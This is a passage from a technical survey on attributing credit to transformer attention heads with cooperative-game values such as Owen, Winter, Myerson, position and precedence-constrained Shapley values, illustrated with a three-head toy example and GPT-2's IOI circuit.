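One level of grouping is not always enough. Suppose again that P and B form a group, and that P consists of two necessary neurons. If we list the group as {P1, P2, B}, B's credit rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the splitting problem recurs within the group.

Eyal Winter's 1989 extension allows groups within groups, and *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) applies it to training data. The Winter value uses only the orders that keep every group together at every level. Here P1 and P2 must be adjacent, and B must come directly before or after the pair. The credits are 1/2 for U, 1/4 for B and 1/8 each for P1 and P2, so P's total is still 1/4. In a transformer, the levels could be features within heads and heads within layers.

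Grouping also reduces the number of measurements, because groups other than the component's own can only be present or absent as a whole. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies nested groups to images, gives the example of six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1's Owen value needs 8 marginal contributions, compared with 32 without groups. If the 12 layers of GPT-2 small are the groups, the number for one head falls from about 10⁴³ to about 4 million, which is still too many to measure in practice.

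### The IOI circuit and the other heads

With two groups, the first step needs only three measurements. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made all three for the IOI circuit and the heads outside it.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating the circuit causes a drop of 4.75 if it goes first and 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 if the other heads are already gone. The circuit's Shapley value is the average of the two, 3.495, which is 95% of the total. The other heads get the remaining 0.19, approximately, because their positive contribution when the circuit is working and their negative contribution when it is ablated nearly cancel.

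Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the harm is not limited to a few unusual prompts.

The other heads can help when the circuit is present and do harm when it is absent because their outputs depend on what the circuit writes to the residual stream. While the circuit works, its S-inhibition heads mark "John" as the name to avoid, and later heads outside the circuit may use this signal to favor "Mary". Without the circuit, the signal is missing, and the other heads may favor "John" because the sentence contains it twice and "Mary" only once.

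This explanation is a guess, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found single heads whose effects change sign in a similar way. Backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. Negative name mover 10.7 goes from lowering it by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 also halves the harm that both negative name movers do.

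The second step would divide the circuit's 3.50 among its 26 heads. This requires measuring the worth of every subset of those heads twice, once with all the heads outside the circuit working and once with all of them ablated, which takes about 134 million measurements. Grouping the 26 heads by their seven roles would reduce this to fewer than 40,000, because at most one role group at a time has to be split into individual heads.

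### Queries, keys and values

An attention head is itself a group of three channels. *Circuit Fingerprints* sets up a game for each head, with these channels as the players. It first runs the right and wrong answers through the model separately and subtracts the resulting vectors to get a direction that separates the two answers. The worth of a coalition of channels is how strongly the head's output points in this direction when only those channels come from the original prompt.

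Suppose a head has the same keys in both prompts and copies the right name only if its query and value vectors both come from the original prompt. The query and value channels then get ½ each, and the key channel gets 0.

In GPT-2 small, the name movers of the IOI circuit get most of their credit through their queries. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by changing their queries. The S-inhibition heads get most of their credit through their keys, perhaps because earlier heads write information at the second "John" that attracts their attention. These results are approximate because the method covers only the last token position and ignores LayerNorm. Its IOI circuits match the full model slightly less closely than those found by two gradient-based methods, with an error of 0.06 against 0.03. That comparison tests the whole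 procedure, so it is only indirect evidence about the Shapley weights.

These channel credits are also not Owen values, because the worth is measured at the head's output rather than the model's answer. The credits would be proportional to Owen values if the rest of the network always responded in proportion to the head's output. A backup head can break this proportionality by completely hiding the effect of a corrupted query in P.

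### Who draws the groups

The grouping can change the credits more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf does.

| Groups | U | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {U} and {P, B} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {U, P} and {B} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {U, B} and {P} | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

A researcher who believes that U and P are the real circuit and B is a spare might choose the groups {U, P} and {B}. The Owen value then gives B exactly 0, because B can join only before or after the whole of {U, P} and adds nothing in either case. This zero comes entirely from the grouping, so it doesn't confirm the researcher's belief. The worths are the same if P and B trade places, so grouping U with B instead would give P 0.

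The architecture offers groups that do not depend on such beliefs. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), for example, uses whole layers as players to decide which layers of a language model to remove. But layers do not match roles well. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover, a negative name mover and four of the backups, while the other two name movers are in layer 9. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) describe a similar problem for images in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. Dividing a picture into a regular grid can cut an object in two, which makes the credits noisier.

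Groups based on measured roles avoid this, but any mistakes in the role labels carry over to the groups. For instance, three of the IOI circuit's "backup" heads do not seem to back up the name movers. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the cooperative game, so credits from different groupings are not directly comparable. Computing credits under several plausible groupings is still worthwhile, because a conclusion that holds under only one depends on that choice. Ideally, the researcher chooses the main grouping before seeing any credits.

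A third option is to let an algorithm find the groups. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, clustered heads that tend to focus their attention sharply on the same inputs. Xu then ablated one cluster per test and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same number of heads. In OLMo 1B, a small language model, removing a cluster of ten heads reduced accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the loss (prediction error), whereas removing random sets slightly lowered the loss. Removing clusters from a second model, Pythia 1B, also did more damage than removing random sets, though in one case only slightly more. The procedure was not fully automatic, because Xu used existing labels of the heads' roles to choose how many clusters to form and which one to test.

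The method failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu sorted the inputs by which experts processed them. In one set of inputs, heads grouped together much more clearly than expected by chance, and Xu found a cluster of 22 heads there. Removing these heads improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on inputs outside that set, so heads that are active together evidently do not always perform a shared function.

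Xu's ablation test can reject a cluster like this one, but it cannot choose among groupings that all pass. In the three-head example, removing {U, P}, {U, B} or {P, B} destroys the behavior completely, so all three pairs would pass, and each leads to different credits.

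## Values for games restricted by a graph

A researcher can use a graph of the connections between components, rather than a grouping of them, to limit which ones can work together. Roger Myerson proposed this approach in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), where the links represent lines of communication between people. If two people cannot reach each other, even through other members of their coalition, they cannot coordinate and earn only what each could earn separately.

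The graph divides any coalition S into connected parts. Two players are in the same part if a chain of links joins them without leaving S. In Myerson's restricted game, S is worth the sum of its parts:

v_g(S) = Σ v(C), summed over the connected parts C of S.

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game. In *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018) call it probably the best-known value that rewards players for connecting others.

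In the three-head example, U feeds P and B, so the natural links are U–P and U–B. The only disconnected coalition is {P, B}. P and B are each worth 0 alone, and their measured worth together is also 0, so the restriction changes nothing. The credits for U, P and B are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Suppose the researcher draws the links U–P and P–B instead. Then {U, B} is disconnected, and its restricted worth is 0 instead of 1. The only remaining dividend is 1 for {U, P}, so the Myerson values are 1/2 for U, 1/2 for P and 0 for B. B loses all its credit because the U–B link is missing, even though U and B produced the behavior without P when measured. If the links were U–B and P–B, P would get 0 instead.

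### Component efficiency and fairness

Myerson showed that only this value satisfies two axioms:

- **Component efficiency:** the credits within each connected part of the graph add up to that part's worth. ("Component" here means a connected part, not a part of a neural network.)
- **Fairness:** deleting a link changes the credit of the players at its two ends by the same amount.

These axioms determine the credits for the links U–P and U–B. With no links, every head gets 0. If U–P is the only link, U and P must gain equally and share a worth of 1, so they get 1/2 each and B gets 0. Likewise, U and B get 1/2 each if U–B is the only link. With both links, deleting U–B must lower the credits of U and B by the same amount, so φ(U) − 1/2 = φ(B). Deleting U–P similarly gives φ(U) − 1/2 = φ(P). Since the three credits add up to 1, φ(U) = 2/3 and φ(P) = φ(B) = 1/6.

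Fairness is a questionable requirement. Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, considers a player who could work equally well with either of two partners. If only one of the two links exists, fairness requires the linked players to split the worth equally, although only one of them had an alternative partner. This objection matters less for a trained network, because its connections are fixed and its components do not bargain.

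Another of Jackson's objections does apply to circuits. The Myerson value uses only the links in the graph and subsets of them, so it would give our three heads the same credits even if an omitted link between P and B could produce the behavior without U. A circuit diagram shows only the connections a researcher chose to keep. The others still exist in the model, but they cannot affect Myerson values computed from the diagram.

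### What a missing link assumes

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which explains predictions about graphs, treats the choice between the Shapley and Myerson values as a modeling decision that helps define the game. A researcher who uses the Myerson value for a neural network needs a reason to trust the graph more than the measurements, because the graph can change the credits only by replacing a measured worth with a different number. If every disconnected coalition is already worth the sum of its connected parts, the restricted game is the same as the measured one and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value.

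A transformer's architecture gives little reason to leave links out. Heads in different layers can nearly always interact, because the later head can read what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, 9,504 (92%) are in different layers. If we link all these pairs, any coalition with heads from at least two layers is connected, since heads in the same layer are all linked to every head in the other layers. The only disconnected coalitions are those with two or more heads, all from a single layer. There are about 49,000 of these among some 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, and the marginal contributions that involve them make up about 0.1% of the weight in a head's Shapley value. The Myerson value would therefore usually be almost the same as the Shapley value, and with a complete graph the two are identical.

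A researcher could draw a sparser graph with only the connections that matter for the task, but running the ablated network already takes its wiring into account. If U could not send a signal to B, {U, B} would have a measured worth of 0, and the ordinary Shapley value would reflect this. Tarkowski and colleagues distinguish values that need a graph as an extra input from ordinary values applied to a game whose worths already depend on a network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* takes the second approach by measuring ablated networks and computing Shapley values.

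Sometimes the architecture alone guarantees that certain components cannot interact. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves this for graph neural networks, which take a graph such as a molecule as input and pass information between neighboring nodes. After three layers, for example, information from a node has traveled at most three links. If the model then combines the nodes' results linearly, a set of input nodes has a dividend of 0 unless they all lie within three links of the same node. The measured worths already satisfy this restriction, so no one has to impose it.

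### Heads that meet only at the output

The restricted game also assumes that the effects of disconnected parts add up. This can be wrong even if neither part sends the other a signal. Suppose U always runs and is not a player, so P and B are each worth 1 alone and 1 together. Neither feeds the other, so a researcher might draw no link between them. The restricted worth of {P, B} is then 2, and each head gets a credit of 1. The credits satisfy component efficiency, but they add up to twice the behavior's actual worth because the restricted game counts the heads' redundant effect twice.

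The choice of metric can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 2 to a logit difference, either head alone raises the probability of the right name from 50% to 88%, or by 38 percentage points. If the graph doesn't link the heads, the pair's value in the restricted game is 76 points, which implies a probability of 126%.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) divides credit among the AI agents in a team. In one of the arrangements it studies, the agents do not communicate. With an empty graph, the Myerson value would have credited each of these agents only with what it achieves alone. The study instead used a complete graph, which makes the Myerson value equal to the Shapley value.

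In a later article, *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, Myerson replaced links with "conferences" that can have more than two members. Any two heads that meet at the output can interact there without the other heads, so every pair would need its own conference, which amounts to linking them all.

For small games, a researcher can test a proposed graph by comparing each disconnected coalition's measured worth with the sum of its connected parts' worths. Aghilar and colleagues measured every coalition in their ten-head IOI game in about 21 minutes on a single CPU, including repeats with five samples of prompts. Pairs among the four S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.200 and an average redundancy of 0.039, although heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. These averages use each pair's largest effects over all coalitions, so the effects may occur only when a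 name mover is present, which would connect the two heads in most graphs. The worths of the individual coalitions would show whether the effects also occur without one.

### Deleting a link and cutting a connection

Deleting a link from Myerson's graph is different from cutting a connection in the model. Suppose head U feeds head P, both are necessary for the behavior, and a third head, C, plays no part in it. If the graph links all three heads, U and P get 1/2 each and C gets 0.

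If the link U–P is deleted, the restricted worth of {U, P} falls to 0, but {U, P, C} is still worth 1 because C connects the other two. All three heads are then necessary in the restricted game, so each gets 1/3, and C gains credit even though it does nothing.

A researcher could cut the actual connection by using path patching to give P a corrupted version of U's output while leaving everything else unchanged. P then lacks the signal in every coalition because C does not pass it on, so every coalition has a worth of 0 and every component gets a credit of 0.

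The restricted game assumes that any chain of links can replace a direct one. This is reasonable for people, who can relay a message, but an attention head passes on only what its weights extract. Jackson makes a similar criticism in economic terms, noting that three players in Myerson's game produce the same worth whether all are directly linked or two are connected only through the third.

### Credit for connections

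Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) avoid this assumption by giving each set of links its own worth. In a neural network, one can measure the worth of a set of connections by leaving them intact and corrupting all the others. If C is a bystander, the links U–C and C–P are then worth 0 together, as they should be. This approach better fits circuits that researchers describe as sets of connections.

One can still credit the heads directly by extending the Myerson value to these games. When a head joins a coalition, all its links to heads already present become active, and the head gets the resulting change in worth. For the links U–P and U–B, this again gives 2/3 to U and 1/6 each to P and B, as in Jackson's equivalent example.

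The position value, which Meessen introduced in 1988, credits the links first. In Wiese's formulation, the links are the players of a new game, and each original player gets half the Shapley value of every link it has. The worth of a set of links originally came from Myerson's restricted game, but the same rule works with measured worths. In the three-head example, either link is enough to produce the behavior, so the links U–P and U–B get 1/2 each. U gets half of each link's value, or 1/2 in total, and P and B get 1/4 each.

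*Difference between the Position Value and the Myerson Value* (Kongo, 2007) relates the two rules by dividing each link between its ends. Each end owns half of the link, and the link works only when both halves are present. If the four halves in our example can join in any order, each gets 1/4. U owns two of them, so the heads get the position values 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If each head's halves form a group and we apply the Owen value, the heads get the Myerson values 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Myerson value therefore suits experiments that remove whole heads, while the position value suits those that remove connections separately. The players in *Circuit Fingerprints* are a head's three channels, so its connection scores are not Shapley values of a game among connections.

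Dividing each link's credit equally between its ends can be misleading. In a chain of three heads that are all necessary, each of the two links gets 1/2, so the middle head gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. The Shapley value gives each head 1/3. The middle head gets more only because it has two links, although losing any one head would do the same damage.

The position value also depends on whether the graph includes connections to the output. If we add links from P and B to the output, the behavior needs both links on P's route or both on B's. Each of the four links gets 1/4, and U, P, B and the output also get 1/4 each. Half of U's previous credit therefore goes to the output, which is not a head. For a circuit made of connections, it is often clearer to report credits for the links without dividing them among the heads.

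The amount of computation is also a problem. If each pair of GPT-2 small's heads in different layers had one connection, there would be 2⁹⁵⁰⁴ sets of connections, compared with 2¹⁴⁴ sets of heads.

### Sharing the surplus with neighbors

In 2020, Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro proposed a value that takes account of the graph without Myerson's fairness axiom. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, use it to explain graph neural networks. It starts from the surplus that a coalition S creates with a neighboring player j:

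p(j, S) = v(S with j) − v(S) − v({j}).

Each connected coalition then receives a small fraction τ of its surpluses:

v*(S) = v(S) + τ · Σ p(j, S), summed over all neighbors j of S.

The worth of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the worths of its connected components, as in Myerson's game. If τ is small enough, repeating this step produces a sequence of games that converges to one in which each coalition's worth is the sum of its members' individual worths. A player's Hamiache–Navarro value is its worth in this limit game.

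With the links U–P and U–B, U creates a surplus of 1 with each of the other two heads. After the first round, U is worth 2τ, while P and B are worth τ each because they have only one neighbor. P and B are symmetric, so U gains twice as much as either of them in every later round. The final worths must add up to 1, so they are 1/2 for U and 1/4 each for P and B.

The table gives the credits of U, P and B, in that order, for three graphs. Myerson's connectivity rule determines the worth of a set of links.

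| Links in the graph | Myerson | Position | Hamiache–Navarro |
|---|---|---|---|
| U–P, U–B | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| U–P, P–B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The second row shows that neither alternative corrects for a wrong graph. None of the three rules uses the measured worth of {U, B}, because that set is disconnected in the graph. The Hamiache–Navarro value also gives more credit to the middle of a chain. For three necessary heads in series, it assigns 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, as the position value does.

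### Evidence from text, images and molecules

The main evidence for using graphs this way comes from methods that credit a model's inputs instead of its internal parts. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) explain text classifiers by treating words as players and linking each word to the next. L-Shapley, the local version, computes a word's Shapley value using only words within k links. C-Shapley, the connected version, uses only unbroken sequences within that neighborhood. The number of model runs per word grows exponentially with k for L-Shapley but only as k² for C-Shapley.

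L-Shapley and C-Shapley both have error bounds that depend on the data. Suppose distant words give almost no further information about a word once we know the words near it, whether or not we also know the model's output. If a measure of the remaining dependence is at most ε, L-Shapley's average error relative to the Shapley value is at most 4ε. Under a similar condition on connected sequences, C-Shapley's is at most 6ε. If the effects of disconnected sets of words are also additive, C-Shapley with no limit on distance is meant to equal the Myerson value.

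Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in C-Shapley's weights, which are correct only away from the ends of a line. For the first word in a three-word sentence, the original weights are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30 for sequences of one, two and three words. They should be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. In general, suppose a connected set C contains player i and has l neighbors outside it. When i joins, C is the connected part around i if the other members of C are already present and the l neighbors are not. The correct weight is the probability of this in a random order:

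(|C| − 1)! · l! / (|C| + l)!

Chen and colleagues argue that connected sequences of words are more natural inputs than disconnected ones. In "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", "not" matters mainly because of the words nearby. The ordinary Shapley value also requires the model's response to fragments such as "It not heartwarming". A model rarely encounters such fragments in training, so its response may mean little, which is a reason to trust a graph over measurements on those fragments.

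"L-Shapley and C-Shapley: Efficient Model Interpretation for Structured Data" compared the methods by masking the words with the most credit and recording how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. Each method could run the model four times per word. L-Shapley did best on movie reviews, both new methods beat the alternatives on news articles, and C-Shapley did best by a large margin on questions and answers from Yahoo. C-Shapley also did best on two sets of images, with pixels as the players. The alternatives included estimates of the ordinary Shapley value from the same small number of runs, so the results show that using a limited number of runs on nearby words and pixels works well, but not that the Myerson value would beat an exact Shapley value.

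GStarX applies the Hamiache–Navarro value to molecules, sentences and synthetic graphs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's prediction changed when they removed the highest-scoring nodes and whether it stayed the same when they kept only those nodes. They combined the two results into one score. GStarX scored highest on four of six datasets and averaged 0.573, compared with 0.557 and 0.511 for two methods based on the Shapley value. Its largest advantage was on a molecule dataset with only 20 test examples. One of the Shapley-based methods can select only a single connected group of nodes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of value.

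In one of these molecules, chemists hold a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms responsible for the tendency to cause mutations. GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms, and these preserved the model's prediction better than the full group did. The best explanation was therefore a set of atoms with no bonds between them, even though GStarX uses bonds to assign credit.

These results mostly do not apply to attention heads. Sentences and molecules come with a graph in which neighbors tend to interact, but heads have no comparable structure. The error bounds for L-Shapley and C-Shapley concern dependence among input features, so they do not apply to heads that a researcher switches on and off. Using a graph would also save little computation, because almost every coalition of heads is connected through the residual stream. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction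 Index* (2024) extends the Myerson value to interactions, but again for the nodes of an input graph.

An ablated network can be in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the concern about unnatural inputs applies here. But connectedness is a poor predictor of which coalitions avoid such states. For example, a coalition with one head from each layer of GPT-2 small is connected, even though 132 of the model's 144 heads are ablated.

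## Values that respect the direction of computation

The links in Myerson's graph have no direction, but a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. U computes its output before P and B do, so neither of them can affect U. The Shapley value ignores this, because P or B joins before U in four of the six orders it averages over.

Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, proposed averaging a player's marginal contributions only over the orders that respect a given hierarchy. In their version, a player can join only after all its subordinates have joined. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use a more general formula that gives each order π a weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1:

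φ_w(i) = Σ w(π) · [v(players before i, with i) − v(players before i)], summed over all orders π.

The Shapley value puts equal weight on every order in which the components can join. Faigle and Kern's value puts equal weight on the permitted orders and 0 on the rest. For a network, the permitted orders can be those in which upstream heads join first or those in which downstream heads join first.

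| Permitted orders | U | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Upstream first (U, P, B and U, B, P) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Downstream first (P, B, U and B, P, U) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Upstream-first credit is what a head adds when everything before it is in place and everything after it is still ablated. U gets no credit because no working head reads its signal yet. Downstream-first credit is what a head adds when everything that reads from it is already in place. U then gets all the credit, as it does when it alone is removed.

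Neither order divides credit sensibly along a chain. If three heads in series are equally necessary, upstream-first orders give all the credit to the last head and downstream-first orders give it all to the first.

Both rules give up the symmetry axiom. If U and P were the only heads, they would make the same marginal contributions, but an upstream-first order would give U a value of 0 and P a value of 1. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom hold for any choice of weights, so without symmetry many rules are possible, and the researcher has to justify the weights chosen.

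Faigle and Kern replaced symmetry with another axiom, which Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, call hierarchical strength. If a group is worth 1 when it contains every member of a set T and 0 otherwise, the axiom requires the members of T to share the 1 in proportion to the number of permitted orders in which each is the last of T to join. With this axiom, the value is unique again.

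Algaba and van den Brink also describe a flaw in Faigle and Kern's value: players with no effect can change the credit of the others. Suppose eight dead heads follow P in a chain, each reading only from the one before. In upstream-first orders P must join before all eight, so it usually joins before B too. P's credit rises from 1/2 to 9/10, and B's falls to 1/10. A variant called the hierarchical solution divides each set's dividend using only the order among that set's members, which restores P and B to 1/2 each.

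### What happens to the absent players

Frye and colleagues designed their value for the input features of a prediction model, where upstream-first orders have the opposite effect and favor root causes. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it was right 85% of the time. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest upstream-first value, roughly 3% of accuracy.

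The difference comes from how each game treats absent players. In the census game, a coalition's worth is an average over the values that absent features are likely to have, given the features that are present. A person's sex helps predict their occupation and working hours, so it gets credit for those features before they join. In an ablated network, an absent head's output does not depend on which heads are present, so U gets no credit through P before P joins.

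Removing heads instead of adding them gives the root-cause reading. Removing U first does 1 unit of damage, and removing P and B afterwards does none, so U, P and B get credits of 1, 0 and 0. These match the downstream-first credits in the table because removing heads in one order gives the same credits as adding them in the reverse order. Unlike the Shapley value, an asymmetric value depends on whether components are added or removed, so "upstream first" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which was done.

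*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still averages over all orders of the features but changes how each coalition's worth is calculated. The method sets the features in a coalition to their actual values by intervention and lets the others vary according to their causes, so the credits reflect each feature's total effect. In *shapr* (2025), a software package for this method and the asymmetric one, the user supplies a partial causal order and marks which groups of features may share a hidden cause. Hidden causes are less of a problem in a neural network because a researcher can intervene on any component directly.

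A similar game for the three heads starts from a run in which only U's signal is corrupted. We insert the clean outputs of some heads and let the others recompute. Suppose P writes the answer in the intact network and B writes it only if it is missing. Inserting U's clean output restores the answer because P then responds to it, and inserting P's clean output also restores it. B's clean output is empty, so inserting it does nothing. A coalition is therefore worth 1 if it contains U or P.

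| Orders | U | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Upstream first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Downstream first | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B gets no credit under any of these orders, because the experiment uses what each head wrote in the intact run.

### One layer at a time

Restricting the orders in which components join can make it possible to compute values exactly in a real network. Suppose every head in GPT-2 small must join after all the heads in earlier layers. Each permitted coalition then consists of all the heads in the first k layers plus any subset of the heads in the next layer. There are only 49,141 such coalitions, so a researcher could measure them all and compute exact upstream-first credits for all 144 heads.

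These coalitions also avoid some of the unnatural states that ablation creates. Every working head receives its normal input, because all the layers before it are intact. Downstream-first orders have just as many coalitions, but in most of them the working heads lack the early layers they depend on.

With credits computed this way, those for the first k layers add up to the worth of the network with only those layers' heads working. Frye and colleagues tested the same property on a model that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, divided into 178 time steps. The credits for the steps up to any point closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained on those steps alone. Because later steps mostly repeated information from earlier ones, the credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed spread over the whole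 signal.

An upstream-first order should likewise give more credit to the earliest of several redundant heads. In the IOI circuit, it would probably give little credit to the S-inhibition heads of layers 7 and 8, because they would join before the name movers they steer. A downstream-first order would probably give little credit to the name movers, because they would join before the S-inhibition heads.

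### Permission from upstream

A hierarchy can also restrict which coalitions can act. Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, give the example of a seller who values an object at $10 and two buyers who value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley values are $21.67 for the seller, $1.67 for the first buyer and $6.67 for the second. If the first buyer owns the object and the seller needs that buyer's permission, the values become $13.33, $13.33 and $3.33.

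In the conjunctive version, a player needs permission from all its superiors. A coalition's restricted worth is therefore the worth of the members whose superiors are all in the coalition. The permission value is the Shapley value of this restricted game. In the disjunctive version, a player needs permission from only one direct superior, provided that superior can also act.

If U is the superior of P and B, the only coalitions that lack permission are {P}, {B} and {P, B}. Their measured worths are already 0, so both versions leave the game unchanged and the credits are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Gilles and colleagues prove in general that the conjunctive restriction is a projection, so applying it to a game that already satisfies it has no effect.

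The disjunctive and conjunctive versions can differ when a head has two superiors. Suppose head Q needs a signal that either D or I can supply, much as the S-inhibition heads read both the duplicate-token and the induction heads. The coalitions {D, Q} and {I, Q} each have measured worth 1. The disjunctive version keeps these worths and gives Q 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. The conjunctive version replaces both worths with 0, because each coalition lacks one of Q's superiors, and gives every head 1/3. If Q needed both signals, the measured worths would already be 0 and neither version would change anything.

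Like Myerson's graph, a permission structure affects the credits only where it overrides a measurement. The conjunctive version can give credit to a head that has no effect, because it divides each dividend equally among a set's members and all their superiors. Suppose the researcher draws such a head, C, as a second superior of P. The credits become 7/12 for U, 1/4 for B and 1/12 each for P and C. In a transformer's full wiring, every earlier head is a superior of every later one, so one missing head in the first layer would disable all the layers after it.

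### Credit on the edges

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, assign credit to the edges of a directed graph instead of its nodes. They consider every cut that separates the graph's sources from its output. The edges that cross a cut carry everything the output side receives. Shapley Flow is the only assignment that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits of the edges crossing any cut add up to the total change in the output.
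- **Boundary consistency:** an edge gets the same credit for every cut it crosses.
- **Linearity:** credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their credits.
- **Dummy player:** an edge that never changes the output gets 0.

The credit entering a component therefore equals the credit leaving it. The method has no separate symmetry axiom, but it averages over the possible sequences of messages with equal weight.

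The calculation starts with every component at its value in the corrupted run. A source sends its clean value along one outgoing edge. The component at the other end recomputes its output and sends it on, one edge at a time, until the effect reaches the network's output. Every edge on the route gets credit for the resulting change. The source uses its next edge only after this is done. The final credits are averages over all the orders in which each component could use its edges.

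In the three-head example, U sends its signal to P and B, and either can pass the answer to the output. If U sends to P first, the edges U→P and P→output get 1 each, and the route through B adds nothing. If U sends to B first, the route through B gets the credit instead. On average, each of the four edges gets 1/2, and the two edges crossing any cut add up to 1.

A component's credit is the sum of the credit on its outgoing edges, so U gets 1, and P and B get 1/2 each. These add up to 2 because credit that passes through U also passes through P or B. The position value avoids this double counting by dividing each link's credit between its two ends.

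Shapley Flow works especially well for components in series. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested it on a chain of four variables, each a copy of the one before, with a model that uses only the last. Upstream-first asymmetric values gave all the credit to the first variable, while SHAP, computed as if the variables were independent, gave it all to the last. Shapley Flow gave full credit to every edge in the chain, so it did not have to divide credit among links that were all necessary.

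The main obstacle in a transformer is the number of routes. A route through GPT-2 small's attention heads can use one of 12 heads in each of the 12 layers or skip the layer, which makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes. Each pass of the calculation has to follow them all, so the method is practical only for small circuits, in which a researcher has already decided which edges to keep.

### Attention as a flow

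Some researchers treat attention weights as a flow network. Each weight is the capacity of a pipe between token positions in neighboring layers, and an algorithm finds the largest flow the pipes can carry. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) take the positions in one layer as the players and define a coalition's worth as the flow through its members. They argue that blocking one position does not affect the flow through the others, because positions in the same layer do not feed into each other. If so, a position's marginal contribution always equals its own flow, and that flow is its Shapley value.

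This argument works only within a single layer. Every layer carries the whole flow, so adding up the flows of positions in different layers counts some of it twice.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a mistake even in the single-layer case. Positions in one layer can compete for capacity downstream. Suppose two positions can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either one alone delivers 0.5, and so do both together. The two are symmetric, so they should get 0.25 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may send all 0.5 through one of them.

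Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate the flow only once, for the full network. If we keep that flow fixed when positions are blocked, the positions' flows are Shapley values, but of a game that depends on which of several equally large flows the algorithm returned. This is the same problem as with P and B, since the two positions are substitutes and a single run uses one of them.

Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each position and define a coalition's worth as the sum of its members' flows. This definition makes the game additive, so each position's Shapley value is its own flow, a result they call trivial. In the example, each position gets 0.5, and the credits add up to twice what the network can carry.

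Neither version measures what a head contributes to an answer. The capacities include the attention weights but not the information the heads copy, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow does not reflect whether the prediction is correct.

### Dividing dividends unequally

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) keeps the dividends but divides each one according to how the joint effect builds up as one input is changed into another, such as a rejected loan application into a version that the model would accept. It breaks each feature's change into small steps and treats the steps as players. The worth of a set of steps is how much of the joint effect has appeared after those steps are taken. A feature's share of the dividend is the sum of its steps' Shapley values.

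With one step per feature, the shares are equal. With many small steps and a smooth model, they approach the result of changing all the features together at the same rate:

share of i = ∫ ∂r/∂t_i dτ, with every t equal to τ as τ runs from 0 to 1.

Here t_i is the fraction of feature i's change that has taken place, and r is the joint effect at that point.

The same idea would apply to partly ablated heads. Suppose U and P are the only heads, and scaling U's signal by t_U and P's output by t_P gives a joint effect of t_U² · t_P. U's share is then ∫ 2τ · τ dτ = 2/3, and P's is ∫ τ² dτ = 1/3. U gets more than half because the effect grows with the square of t_U but only linearly with t_P. Switching the heads fully on or off would not reveal this difference.

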